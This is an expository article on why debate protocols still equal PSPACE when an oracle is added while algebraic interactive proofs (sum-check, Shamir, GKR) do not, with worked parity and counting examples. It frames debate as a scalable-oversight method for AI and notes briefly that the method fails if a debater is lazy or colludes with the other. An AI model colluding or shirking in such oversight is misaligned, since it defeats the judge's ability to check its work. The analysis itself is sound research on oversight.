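# Why debate relativizes and algebraic interactive proofs do not

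## What are a debate, an interactive proof and an oracle?

Debate and interactive proof are procedures that let a weak checker learn the answer to a problem it could not solve alone. Both belong to computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In an interactive proof, the checker questions one powerful party, which may be lying. In a debate, it listens to two powerful parties that argue for opposite answers. Both procedures can settle every problem in a large class called PSPACE, and no problem outside it.

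Debate and interactive proofs can differ in power when everyone involved may also consult a black box, a device that answers any question in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. Debate can still decide everything that a PSPACE machine can compute with the help of the box, but for some boxes, interactive proofs cannot. Two equal classes can therefore become unequal when both are given the same box. This seems paradoxical, and resolving it takes fairly careful definitions.

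### Verifiers, provers and PSPACE

The weak checker is called the verifier. It runs in polynomial time, meaning it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n² or n³, on an input of n bits. A verifier that is a person, or that has to decide who won a debate, is usually called a judge. The powerful parties are called provers, or debaters in a debate. In the basic definitions they have unlimited computing power, and the verifier has no reason to trust them.

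In the simplest arrangement, the prover sends the verifier a single message. For example, to prove that a huge Sudoku has a solution, the prover sends the completed grid and the verifier checks the rows, columns and boxes. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs like this one, and P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time machine can solve without help.

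PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with memory polynomial in n, however long it runs. The machine can reuse its memory, so it may run for exponentially many steps. For example, counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ by brute force means testing about 10³⁰ numbers, but the count never needs more than 100 binary digits. Finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is also in PSPACE, as is simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps if its state stays small.

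### Formulas as games

A Boolean formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A quantified Boolean formula also puts "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀) in front of each variable. The order matters, since ∀y ∃x (x ≠ y) is true, because x can be chosen after y, while ∃x ∀y (x ≠ y) is false. Deciding whether such a formula is true is a complete problem for PSPACE, which means that any other problem in the class can be translated quickly into it.

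Each such formula is also a game. One player sets the ∃ variables and wants the formula to be true, the other sets the ∀ variables and wants it to be false, and they move in the order of the quantifiers. The formula is true exactly when the ∃ player can win whatever the other player does. Computation defined this way is called alternation. For example, "White mates in two" means that there exists a white move such that for every black reply there exists a white move that gives mate.

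*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, a zero-sum game of this kind, as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them wins. To study how powerful debate could be in principle, the paper replaces the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads the question q and the statements and outputs a single bit. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win exactly when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Every further statement adds a quantifier. When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

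For example, suppose Alice claims a total for the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ and a count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this for about a hundred rounds, until a single number remains. The judge, H, tests whether that number is prime. In all, H does some addition and subtraction and one primality test.

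All of this depends on optimal play. If Bob is lazy, colludes with Alice, or cannot find the wrong half, the judge learns nothing. Irving and colleagues state this assumption as the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

### One prover and some coins

An interactive proof has a single prover and no opponent. The prover and verifier exchange polynomially many messages, and the verifier may toss coins that the prover cannot predict. If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability. If the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with probability above, say, 1/3. This second condition is called soundness, and repeating the protocol makes the error probability arbitrarily small.

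In a standard illustration, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that the prover claims differ in colour. The verifier hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped. A prover who can see a difference always answers correctly. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly in all twenty of twenty rounds is below one in a million. The coin tosses are necessary because a prover who could foresee every question could write out the whole conversation in advance, which would reduce the procedure to NP.

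IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs. Two groups introduced the idea independently in 1985. By the early 1990s, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, had shown that IP = PSPACE. Their method turns a logical formula into a polynomial and tests the polynomial at random points.

An interactive proof protects the verifier against any prover, except for a small chance of error. The judge in a debate needs neither randomness nor algebra, but one of the debaters must argue for the correct answer. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this a demanding requirement for AI models, since the two debaters must also be equally capable.

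### Machines with an oracle

An oracle is the black box written as a mathematical function O, which takes a string of bits and returns one bit, "yes" or "no". O does not have to be computable. *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (Baker, Gill and Solovay, 1975) uses a model in which a machine writes its question on a special query tape and enters a query state. In the next step it moves to a "yes" state or a "no" state, depending on O.

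Pᴼ is the class of problems that polynomial-time machines can solve when they can query O, and the superscript means the same in NPᴼ, PSPACEᴼ and IPᴼ. In IPᴼ, both the prover and the verifier can query O, and in a debate relative to O, the judge and both debaters can. If, for example, O determines whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable, then Pᴼ contains all of NP, because a polynomial-time machine can translate any instance of an NP problem into a Boolean formula and query O once.

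The superscript is slightly misleading. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that it is a misnomer to speak of giving an oracle to a class. A class is only a set of problems, and the oracle goes to the machines that define it. IP and PSPACE are the same set of problems, but IP is defined by a conversation that uses coin flips and PSPACE by a single machine with limited memory. This resolves the paradox, because the two kinds of machine are not guaranteed to solve the same problems once both are given O.

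### Two senses of "relativize"

People apply the word "relativize" to both proofs and statements, with a different meaning for each. A proof relativizes if every step still holds when all the machines in it have access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. A statement relativizes if it is true relative to every oracle. Lee, Liu and Okpara (2003) conflate the two in *Lecture 8*, notes from a university course in complexity theory. They remark that many proofs relativize, then explain this as the theorem being true for arbitrary oracles. This confusion is usually harmless. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use the second sense in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, where they call a proof system relativizing if its guarantees hold with respect to any oracle.

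If a proof relativizes, so does the statement it proves, but a statement can relativize even when one of its proofs does not. For example, polynomial memory is enough to solve every problem in co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. The direct proof tries every candidate for a short proof of "no", reusing the same memory each time. This works with any oracle, so the claim relativizes. Another proof uses algebra to give each co-NP problem an interactive proof, then simulates the interaction in polynomial memory. This second proof does not relativize, because Fortnow and Sipser built an oracle relative to which some co-NP problem has no interactive proof.

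IP = PSPACE is false relative to the same oracle, so no proof of it can relativize, including the known algebraic one. For debate, by contrast, there is a short proof that relativizes.

### What the 1975 oracles were for

Baker, Gill and Solovay asked whether P = NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. They built an oracle A with Pᴬ = NPᴬ and an oracle B with Pᴮ ≠ NPᴮ.

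A can be any PSPACE-complete problem, such as deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. A polynomial-time machine with this oracle can solve any problem in PSPACE by translating it into an instance of A and querying the oracle once. A machine that also guesses solutions can't solve any more problems, because polynomial memory is enough to try every guess and compute A's answers. So both classes equal PSPACE.

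The problem is to decide whether the oracle B answers "yes" to any string of length n. A guessing machine can guess such a string and check it with one query. An ordinary polynomial-time machine can query only polynomially many of the 2ⁿ strings. Baker and colleagues went through all such machines in turn and ran each on a new, large n for which B so far answered only "no". If the machine answered that there was no "yes" string, they changed B to answer "yes" to a string the machine had not queried. If it answered that there was one, they left B unchanged. Every machine on the list therefore gives the wrong answer for some n.

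The answers to P versus NP with A and with B differ, so an argument that works the same way whether or not an oracle is present cannot settle the question. The 1975 paper concluded only that ordinary diagonalization (the technique of making machines fail one at a time, as in the construction of B) was unlikely to be enough. According to Fortnow, nearly every result in complexity theory over the following two decades relativized, and the exceptions he names are results about interactive proofs.

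### How long may a question be?

Oracle results depend on how machines access the oracle. Baker and colleagues noticed that their proofs no longer work if a machine must read the oracle's contents in order from a long tape, instead of querying any string directly.

For PSPACE, it matters whether the query tape counts as memory. A machine with polynomial memory can run for exponentially many steps, so if the tape does not count, it can write exponentially long questions, which a polynomial-time verifier cannot. Aaronson and Wigderson observe in *Algebrization* that IP = PSPACE would then fail trivially relative to an oracle, because the PSPACE machine could consult parts of the oracle that the verifier cannot reach. Debate would fail in the same way. Alternating polynomial time, which is essentially debate, equals PSPACE without an oracle, and Fortnow notes that long questions break this equality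 too.

From here on, oracle questions therefore have polynomial length, and the tape they are written on counts towards the machine's memory. A PSPACE machine may still ask exponentially many questions, one after another. Debate relativizes under this convention but not under the other. A different theorem, which equates alternation in polynomial memory with exponential time, fails to relativize under this convention. The reason for choosing it is that every party can then ask every question, so any remaining difference between debate and interactive proof comes from the protocols.

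AI oversight has made these ideas practically relevant. A person who supervises a powerful model can answer questions about its work, but nobody can write that person's judgement as a formula for an algebraic protocol to use. Chen and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, as does *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), though how well people fit that description is open to dispute.

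### The running example: parity

We can compare the protocols on one small problem, which is to find the parity of a list of oracle answers. The list contains the oracle's answer for each of the N = 2ⁿ strings of length n, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and its parity is odd if the number of 1s is odd. The input matters only through its length n. For n = 3 there are eight answers, and if they are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the parity is odd because there are three 1s.

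The problem is in PSPACEᴼ for every oracle O. A machine can go through the strings in order, query the oracle on each, and flip a single stored bit whenever the answer is "yes". Besides that bit, it stores only the current string and the query, which take roughly 2n bits in all. It needs at least 2ⁿ steps, and for n = 30 it makes more than a billion queries.

Parity is useful because changing any one answer in the list changes the result. Thousands of errors in the same billion answers would not change a majority vote unless the vote was very close, so a verifier could learn a good deal about the majority from a random sample. But if each of the oracle's answers is an independent coin toss, someone who has seen all of them except one still has only an even chance of guessing the parity.

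## Why does the power of debate survive any oracle?

A machine with polynomial memory needs more than a billion oracle queries to find the parity of 2³⁰ answers. In a debate, a judge can settle the same question after thirty short exchanges and one query. The same method works for every computation that fits in polynomial memory, and for every oracle.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models a debate as two debaters, here called Alice and Bob, and a polynomial-time judge. All three are machines that can query the oracle O. Alice argues for 1 ("yes") and Bob for 0 ("no"), and the judge reads their messages and outputs 1 or 0. The number and length of the messages are polynomial in the input length.

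DEBATEᴼ is the class of problems that such debates can decide. A problem is in this class if, for some fixed judge, Alice has a strategy that beats every Bob whenever the answer is "yes", and Bob has a strategy that beats every Alice whenever the answer is "no". The theorem is that DEBATEᴼ = PSPACEᴼ for every oracle O.

*The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE* (Russell and Sundaram, 1993) states this equality for debates that the judge reads in full. Debates behave differently when the judge reads only a few bits. The paper's entire proof of the equality is "By simulation." The proof needs one simulation in each direction, and both are short enough to give here.

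### A machine with little memory can solve the game

One direction of the proof shows that debate can decide only problems in PSPACEᴼ. Every debate is a finite game in which Alice and Bob take turns and one of them must win, so one of them can force a win. A PSPACE machine with access to O has to determine which player can.

It can do so by working backwards from finished debates. The value of a finished debate is the judge's output. On Alice's turn, a position has value 1 when at least one of her possible messages leads to a position with value 1. On Bob's turn, it has value 1 only when all of his possible messages do. Alice can force a win exactly when the opening position has value 1.

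A debate with 20 messages of 50 bits each has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible transcripts, far too many to write down. But the machine can go through them depth first. It follows one transcript to the end, notes the result, steps back to the last message, and tries the next alternative. At any moment it stores only the current transcript (1,000 bits), one provisional result for each of the 20 turns, and the judge's working memory. It reuses this space for the next transcript.

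The machine uses the oracle O only to compute the judge's output. Whenever the judge would query O, the machine makes the same query. The judge runs in polynomial time, so its queries have polynomial length and fit in the machine's memory.

### Halving a computation

The other direction is to show that debate can decide everything in PSPACEᴼ. The debate about counting primes worked because the count for a range is the sum of the counts for its two halves. Not every problem splits this way, but every computation can be split at its middle step.

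Let M be a machine that solves the problem in polynomial memory with the help of O. A configuration of M is a snapshot of everything needed to resume the computation: the memory contents, the position M is reading, its internal state, and any partly written oracle question. M is deterministic and O always gives the same answer to the same question, so each configuration determines the next one.

A configuration is short, but the computation may be extremely long. Goldberg's lecture slides *Space complexity* bound the number of configurations by multiplying the numbers of possible memory contents, reading positions and internal states. For example, a machine with 1,000 memory cells of one bit each and 50 internal states has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 1,000 × 50 configurations, which is less than 2¹⁰¹⁶. If M returned to an earlier configuration, it would loop forever, so a machine that halts must do so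 within that many steps. This remains true with an oracle, because O doesn't change during the computation.

To simplify the debate, we have M clear its memory before it answers "yes", so there is only one accepting configuration. We also have M stay in its final configuration once it finishes, so we can round its running time T up to a power of two.

The debate starts with Alice's claim that M gets from its starting configuration to the accepting one in T steps. Each round then goes as follows:

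1. Alice is defending a claim of the form "M gets from configuration C to configuration C′ in t steps". She states a configuration D, which is supposed to be the one M reaches after t/2 steps.
2. Bob disputes either the claim that M gets from C to D in t/2 steps or the claim that M gets from D to C′ in t/2 steps.
3. The disputed claim becomes the one that Alice defends in the next round.

After log₂ T rounds, the remaining claim covers one step. The judge checks that Alice's configurations before and after this step are well formed and that M's rules lead from the first to the second. If M queries O in this step, the judge makes the same query and compares O's answer with the one that Alice's configurations imply.

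If Alice's opening claim is true, she states the true midpoint in each round. Both halves are then true, so whichever one Bob disputes, the last step is correct and the judge outputs 1. If her opening claim is false, at least one half must be false whatever D she states, because two true halves would make the whole claim true. Bob can find a false half by running M from C for t/2 steps. If the result is not D, he disputes the claim about C and D, and otherwise he disputes the claim about D and C′. By repeating this, he keeps Alice defending a false claim until only one step is left, and the judge rejects it.

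For the machine with 1,000 memory cells, the debate takes at most 1,016 rounds. A configuration takes about 1,016 bits, so Alice writes roughly a million bits, or 130 kilobytes, about a computation that could last longer than the universe has existed. In general, the number of rounds is logarithmic in the running time, and so polynomial in the length of the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the judge's work at about S log T steps for a machine with memory S, including at most one oracle query. This count excludes the debaters' work, since here they have unlimited computing power.

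### The parity debate

Suppose n = 3 and the oracle's answers for the eight strings 000 to 111 are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. There are five 1s, so the parity is odd and the machine's stored bit ends as 1. Alice claims that it ends as 0. To keep the example small, we count querying the next string and updating the bit as one step. Alice then needs to state only the stored bit of a configuration, since everyone knows which string comes next.

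Suppose Alice lies about the total but always states the true midpoint:

| Round | Claim that Alice defends | Midpoint she states | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bit goes from 0 to 0 over answers 1–8 | 1 after four answers | Answers 5–8 |
| 2 | The bit goes from 1 to 0 over answers 5–8 | 1 after six answers | Answers 7–8 |
| 3 | The bit goes from 1 to 0 over answers 7–8 | 0 after seven answers | Answer 8 |

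Alice is left claiming that the bit is 0 both before and after the eighth answer, which is possible only if that answer is 0. The judge queries O on the string 111, receives 1, and decides for Bob.

Alice could also lie about a midpoint. Suppose she says in round 1 that the bit is 0 after four answers. Her claim about answers 5–8 is then that the bit goes from 0 to 0, which is correct because those answers contain two 1s. Bob would lose if he disputed it, so he has to dispute her claim about answers 1–4, which is now wrong, and the judge will query one of those four. Any complete set of midpoints amounts to a list of eight supposed answers with parity 0. The real list has parity 1, so Alice can choose where the two lists differ but can't make them match.

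The oracle's answer for 111 settles the debate only because Bob chose that string when he could have sent the judge to any other. On its own, the answer is no evidence about the parity. If the judge, instead of Bob, chose a half in each round by tossing a coin, Alice could lie about only the eighth answer, and the judge would catch her with probability 1/8. For n = 30, the probability would be less than one in a billion.

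### Alternating machines

The midpoint idea is older than debate. Walter Savitch used it in 1970 to prove that an ordinary machine can do whatever a guessing machine can if it has the square of the guessing machine's memory. To find out whether the guessing machine can get from one configuration to another, Savitch's procedure tries every possible midpoint and checks the two halves one after the other, using the same memory for both.

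Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, in *Alternation* (1981), replaced this search with choices. They defined the alternating machine, which can have several possible next steps. In an existential state, the machine accepts if at least one of these steps leads to acceptance, and in a universal state, it accepts only if all of them do. They also allowed states that reverse the result, but showed that a machine can do without them using no more time or memory. Each branching is like a process that starts several others, waits for their results, and combines them with "or" or "and".

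An alternating machine can check a long computation by guessing a midpoint in an existential state and then checking both halves at once from a universal state. If the computation uses memory S, the machine makes on the order of S such splits, each taking on the order of S steps, so it finishes in time proportional to S². Conversely, Chandra and colleagues showed that an ordinary machine can simulate an alternating one by exploring its tree of branches depth first, using memory proportional to the alternating machine's running time. Together these results show that alternating machines can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems that ordinary machines can solve with polynomial memory.

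Debate is an alternating computation in which people or AI systems make the choices. Alice chooses in the existential states and Bob in the universal ones. The judge follows the single branch they chose and checks whether it accepts. If Alice knows the right midpoint, she can give it in one message, whereas Savitch's procedure has to search for it exhaustively.

### A shorter proof, and what it leaves out

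Irving and colleagues proved their theorem for the case without an oracle by citing the textbook result that every problem in PSPACE can be written as a quantified Boolean formula. The argument extends to any oracle O if the formulas may contain oracle gates, each of which takes a string of variables and is true when O answers "yes" to that string. Alice sets the ∃ variables, Bob sets the ∀ variables, and the judge evaluates the formula on those values, querying O once for each gate.

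This argument works only if deciding the truth of formulas with oracle gates is complete for PSPACEᴼ. The textbook result doesn't imply that, since it concerns machines without an oracle and formulas without gates. Fortnow lets each clause of the formula include a gate and notes that the problem is then complete for PSPACEᴼ. Translating a problem into such a formula doesn't require access to O, because the translation only writes down the gates, and they are queried when someone evaluates the formula.

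To see why the formulas are complete, let Rₜ(C, C′) be a formula that is true when M gets from C to C′ in t steps. The obvious way to build the formula for twice as many steps is

R₂ₜ(C, C′) = ∃D [Rₜ(C, D) and Rₜ(D, C′)].

This contains two copies of Rₜ, so the formula doubles in size each time. For 2³⁰ steps it would contain more than a billion copies of the formula for one step. A universal quantifier avoids the copying:

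R₂ₜ(C, C′) = ∃D ∀(E, F) ∈ {(C, D), (D, C′)} Rₜ(E, F).

Now Rₜ occurs only once, with E and F standing for the two ends of whichever half is being checked. Each doubling of the number of steps adds only enough variables to describe a few configurations, and the formula for 2³⁰ steps contains the one-step formula just once. All the oracle gates are in that one-step formula, where they express that M moved to the right state after its query.

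The ∃D is Alice's midpoint and the ∀ is Bob's choice of a half, so the shorter proof contains the midpoint proof within its claim that the formulas are complete. The shorter proof is a good way to remember the theorem, but someone who doubts that debate survives an oracle would have to check the same steps in either version.

### Conventions that break the equality

Both directions of the proof require oracle questions to be short. If the query tape didn't count as memory, a PSPACE machine could use an n-bit counter to write out 2ⁿ zeros and ask O about that string. The judge can't write a question that long once n is large.

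This is enough to construct an oracle O for which debate is weaker. We go through all possible judges one at a time. For each judge, we pick a new n, large enough that neither this judge nor any earlier one can write 2ⁿ zeros on the input chosen for it, and work out which debater wins with optimal play. The result depends on O only through the judge's queries, so we can still choose O's answer to the string of 2ⁿ zeros. We set it to the opposite of the debate's result. Every judge is then wrong on some input, but the machine is always right.

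The midpoint protocol fails here because a configuration includes the partly written question, which can now be exponentially long. Alice therefore can't fit a midpoint into a message.

The same trouble appears with much smaller memories. In *Some Observations about Relativization of Space Bounded Computations*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues consider machines whose memory is only logarithmic in the input length but which can write polynomially long questions on a free tape. For some oracles, Savitch's theorem is then false. They call limiting questions to the length of the working memory the "simplest and most natural" convention. Their one objection is that a machine with logarithmic memory couldn't submit its own input as a question, and they note that this problem disappears once the memory is at least as long as the input. Russell and Sundaram also limit questions this way, by counting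 the oracle tape as part of the working memory.

Fortnow is less comfortable with any of the options, since each convention prevents some known theorem from relativizing. One of his suggestions is to replace a memory class with the corresponding class of alternating machines whenever an oracle is involved. If PSPACEᴼ were defined that way, debate would equal it almost by definition, and the theorem would arguably have no content. With short questions, though, PSPACEᴼ can be defined without a game. The parity machine is an ordinary loop with a counter and a stored bit, and turning it into a debate requires the midpoint argument.

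The judge must also have access to the oracle. Fortnow treats results in which only some of the machines can query it as a separate way for relativization to go wrong. If only Alice and Bob could query O, the parity debate would end with Alice saying the eighth answer is 0 and Bob saying it is 1, and the judge couldn't tell who was right. The same debater could then force a win for every oracle, even though the parity depends on the oracle.

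Finally, O has to give the same answer whenever anyone repeats a question. Irving and colleagues point out that the midpoint debate works only for deterministic computations. If O answered each query with a fresh coin toss, there would be no single configuration that M reaches halfway, so Alice could not make a definite claim for Bob to refute. For that case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a protocol in which Alice states probabilities instead.

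### Where the oracle enters the proof

The proof uses O in two places. A PSPACE machine that evaluates a finished debate makes the queries that the judge would make, and a judge who checks the last step of a computation makes the query that M would make there. In both cases, O receives a string of bits and returns one bit. The rest of the proof is about messages and configurations, and it is the same for every O.

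Neither the debaters nor the judge needs a formula for O, or any rule that connects its answer on one string to its answers on others. Suppose that the eighth answer in the example were 0 instead of 1, with the other seven unchanged. The parity would be 0 and Alice's claim would be true. She and Bob could go through the same three rounds, and the judge would query O on 111, get 0, and rule in her favour.

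## How does an algebraic interactive proof work, and which step fails with an oracle?

In the parity debate, Alice's lie may be about just one of the oracle's answers. Bob leads the judge to that answer, which a judge checking at random would almost always miss. An interactive proof has no Bob, so its verifier has to rely on random checks. These work because the proof first turns the problem into one about polynomials, where a single error changes the values at almost every point.

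### From formulas to polynomials

Arithmetization replaces each logical operation with arithmetic that gives the same result on 0 and 1. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The formula (x₁ or x₂) and x₃, for example, becomes

p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)x₃.

On the eight strings of three bits, p is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. We can also evaluate p at other numbers. We use the field of 101 elements, which are the numbers 0 to 100, and reduce every result to its remainder after division by 101. In this field 60 + 50 is 9, and −16 is the same as 85. Because 101 is prime, we can divide by anything except 0, and the usual rules for polynomials hold.

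The polynomial p is a low-degree extension of the formula, with degree 1 in each variable. It agrees with the formula on the eight bit strings and is also defined at the million or so other points with coordinates in the field.

Suppose another formula differs from this one only on the string 111. Testing a random bit string reveals the difference with probability 1/8. If we write both formulas as polynomials of degree 1 in each variable, they differ by x₁x₂x₃. This product is zero only when at least one coordinate is zero, so the polynomials disagree at 97% of all points with coordinates in the field.

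The Schwartz–Zippel lemma generalizes this. If a polynomial of total degree d is not identically zero, it is zero at a random point with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. With one variable, each root r contributes a factor (X − r), so there are at most d roots. With more variables, we write the polynomial in powers of x₁. If the highest power is k, its coefficient is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables, so by the lemma for fewer variables it vanishes with probability at most (d − k)/|F|. If it doesn't vanish, at most k values of x₁ are roots, and a random x₁ is one of them with probability at most k/|F|. The two bounds add up to d/|F|.

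### Checking a sum one variable at a time

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, introduced the technique behind the sum-check protocol and used it to verify the permanent of a matrix, which can count the ways to pair N boys with N girls when only some pairs are allowed. They credit Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, with versions that count a formula's satisfying assignments, the settings of its variables that make it true.

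Because p is 1 on satisfying assignments and 0 on all others, the number of satisfying assignments is the sum of p over all eight settings of x₁, x₂ and x₃. The prover claims that this sum is 3. In the first round, it replaces x₁ with a variable X, sums p over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, and sends the verifier the resulting one-variable polynomial, X + 1.

The verifier evaluates the polynomial at 0 and at 1. These values are supposed to be the sums for the two halves of the list, with x₁ = 0 and with x₁ = 1, so they must add up to 3. The verifier then draws a random field element, called a challenge, and substitutes it for x₁. If the challenge is 17, the polynomial has the value 18, and the prover now has to defend the claim that p(17, x₂, x₃) adds up to 18 over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. The next two rounds do the same for x₂ and x₃:

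| Round | Claimed sum | Prover's polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | X + 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 17 − 16X | 17 + 1 = 18 | 5 | 38 |
| 3 | 38 | 38X | 0 + 38 = 38 | 40 | 5 |

No sum remains after round 3. The remaining claim is that p(17, 5, 40) = 5, which the verifier can check alone. It computes 17 + 5 − 17 × 5 = −63 and multiplies by 40 to get −2,520, which is 5 in this field, so it accepts.

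Each round resembles a round of the midpoint debate, in which a claim splits into two halves and Bob disputes one of them. Here the new claim combines both halves instead of picking one. The value at 17 is −16 times the value for the first half plus 17 times the value for the second, so an error in either half almost always produces an error in the new claim.

With 30 variables, the verifier does a little arithmetic in each of 30 rounds, while the prover has to add up more than a billion terms. Bagad, Domb and Thaler write in *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* that in many applications the prover's work grows only in proportion to the number of terms, and that sum-check underlies the cryptographic proof systems with the fastest known provers.

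### How a lying prover fares

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. It can't send the honest polynomial X + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, so it sends 2X + 1, whose values add up to 4. The two lines cross only at X = 0, where both equal 1. If the verifier draws 0, the prover's remaining claim is true, and the prover can finish honestly. With any other challenge, the prover still has a false claim to defend.

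After the challenge 17, the prover's false claim is 35, while the correct value is 18. The prover can continue with 17 + X and then 22X, which pass the checks in rounds 2 and 3. After the challenges 5 and 40, it claims that p(17, 5, 40) = 72. The verifier computes p(17, 5, 40), gets 5, and rejects.

A cleverer prover can choose where the false line crosses the honest one, but the lines still cross at most once in each round, and the prover must commit to its line before it sees the challenge. Its chance of success is therefore at most 1 in 101 in each of the three rounds, and at most 3/101, or about 3%, overall. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives the general bound as md/|F| for a polynomial with m variables and degree at most d in each.

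This bound holds however much computing power the prover has, and it shrinks quickly as the field grows. For 30 variables of degree 1 and a prime near 2⁶¹, it is below one in 10¹⁶. The field must also be larger than the largest possible count, because two counts that differ by a multiple of the prime would look the same.

The verifier must reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Otherwise the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that is wrong at X = 0 and right at the other 100 elements of the field, and the verifier would miss the error in that round with probability 100/101.

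### From counting to all quantified formulas

An interactive proof for counting satisfying assignments gives every problem in co-NP an interactive proof, since a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the count is 0. *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) extended the method to quantified Boolean formulas, and so to all of PSPACE.

In this version, ∃x adds the values at x = 0 and x = 1, as before, and ∀x multiplies them, so a true formula has a positive value and a false one has the value 0. The value can be far too large to write down, so the prover names a prime that does not divide it, and both parties calculate modulo that prime. The rounds are the same as in sum-check, except that for each ∀ the verifier checks a product instead of a sum.

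The products create a new problem because they can raise the polynomial's degree. For example, "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true" becomes x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which has degree 1 in x₁. Putting ∀x₂ in front multiplies the values at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which gives x₁(1 − x₁), of degree 2. Each further ∀ can double the degree. After 30 of them, the prover might have to send a polynomial with a billion coefficients, and the error bound would be useless unless the field had more than a billion elements.

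Shamir's solution was to restrict the formulas. A formula is simple if at most one ∀ stands between any occurrence of a variable and the quantifier that introduces it, so the degree in that variable can double only once. SLMath's *Worksheet 3* (2023), a course handout on this proof, gives two examples:

- ∀x₁∀x₂∃x₃ ((x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ x₃) is simple. It is the formula from the worked run with quantifiers in front, and it is false because x₁ and x₂ could both be 0.
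- ∃x₁∀x₂ ((x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ ∀x₃ (x₁ ∨ x₃)) isn't simple, because both ∀x₂ and ∀x₃ stand between ∃x₁ and the last x₁.

We can make any formula simple by adding, after each ∀, new variables that copy the old ones.

Shen later found another way, which Lund and colleagues call a degree-reduction operator. Since x² equals x when x is 0 or 1, we can replace every power of a variable with the variable itself without changing the formula's value on those inputs. In the example above, x₁ − x₁² becomes x₁ − x₁, which is 0. This is correct because no value of x₁ makes exactly one of x₁ and x₂ true for both values of x₂.

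Each replacement adds one round. To check a claimed value of the reduced polynomial at a point r, the verifier asks the prover for the unreduced polynomial g(X) and checks that (1 − r)g(0) + r·g(1) equals the claimed value. It then draws a new challenge and continues with g. For 30 variables, this adds fewer than 500 rounds.

These constructions give an interactive proof for every problem in PSPACE. Conversely, any problem with an interactive proof can be decided using polynomial memory. The proof uses the same depth-first evaluation as for debate, with an average over the verifier's coin tosses in place of Bob's choices. This direction also holds for every oracle.

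### A prover that could exist

In Shamir's protocol, the honest prover has to solve PSPACE-complete problems. Thaler (2017) points out in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation* that nothing in the real world can do this for large instances in the worst case. Applying the same protocols to easier problems doesn't help much because, as Goldwasser and colleagues note, the honest prover would still need more than polynomial time, even for problems that a machine can solve with logarithmic memory.

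The GKR protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, first published in 2008, is doubly efficient. The honest prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier does far less work than it would take to run the computation itself. Soundness still holds against provers with unlimited computing power.

GKR works on a circuit, a network of addition and multiplication gates arranged in layers, with each layer taking its inputs from the one below. The size S is the number of gates. The depth d is the number of layers, which is roughly how long the computation would take if all the gates in a layer worked in parallel. For example, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, but a circuit can do it in about 11 layers, one to multiply and ten to add the products in pairs.

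The verifier starts with a claim about the output and works down to the input. Let Vᵢ be the low-degree extension of the gate values in layer i, where layer 0 is the output and layer d the input. A value of Vᵢ at any point z is a weighted sum of the gate values in layer i, and each of these comes from two gates in layer i + 1. So

Vᵢ(z) = Σ w(z, g) · [add(g, k, l) · (Vᵢ₊₁(k) + Vᵢ₊₁(l)) + mult(g, k, l) · Vᵢ₊₁(k) · Vᵢ₊₁(l)],

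where the sum runs over every gate g in layer i and all pairs of gates k and l in layer i + 1. The weight w depends only on z and the position of g. The function add is 1 if g adds the values of k and l, and 0 otherwise, and mult does the same for multiplication.

For each layer, the protocol goes through these steps:

1. The prover and verifier run sum-check on this formula, using low-degree extensions of add and mult. At the end, the verifier needs the value of Vᵢ₊₁ at two random points, and the prover states both values.
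2. To reduce these two claims to one, the prover sends the polynomial that Vᵢ₊₁ follows along the straight line through the two points.
3. The verifier checks that this polynomial matches the two stated values, then draws a random point on the line. The value there becomes the claim for the next layer.

Lund and colleagues merge two claims about permanents in the same way.

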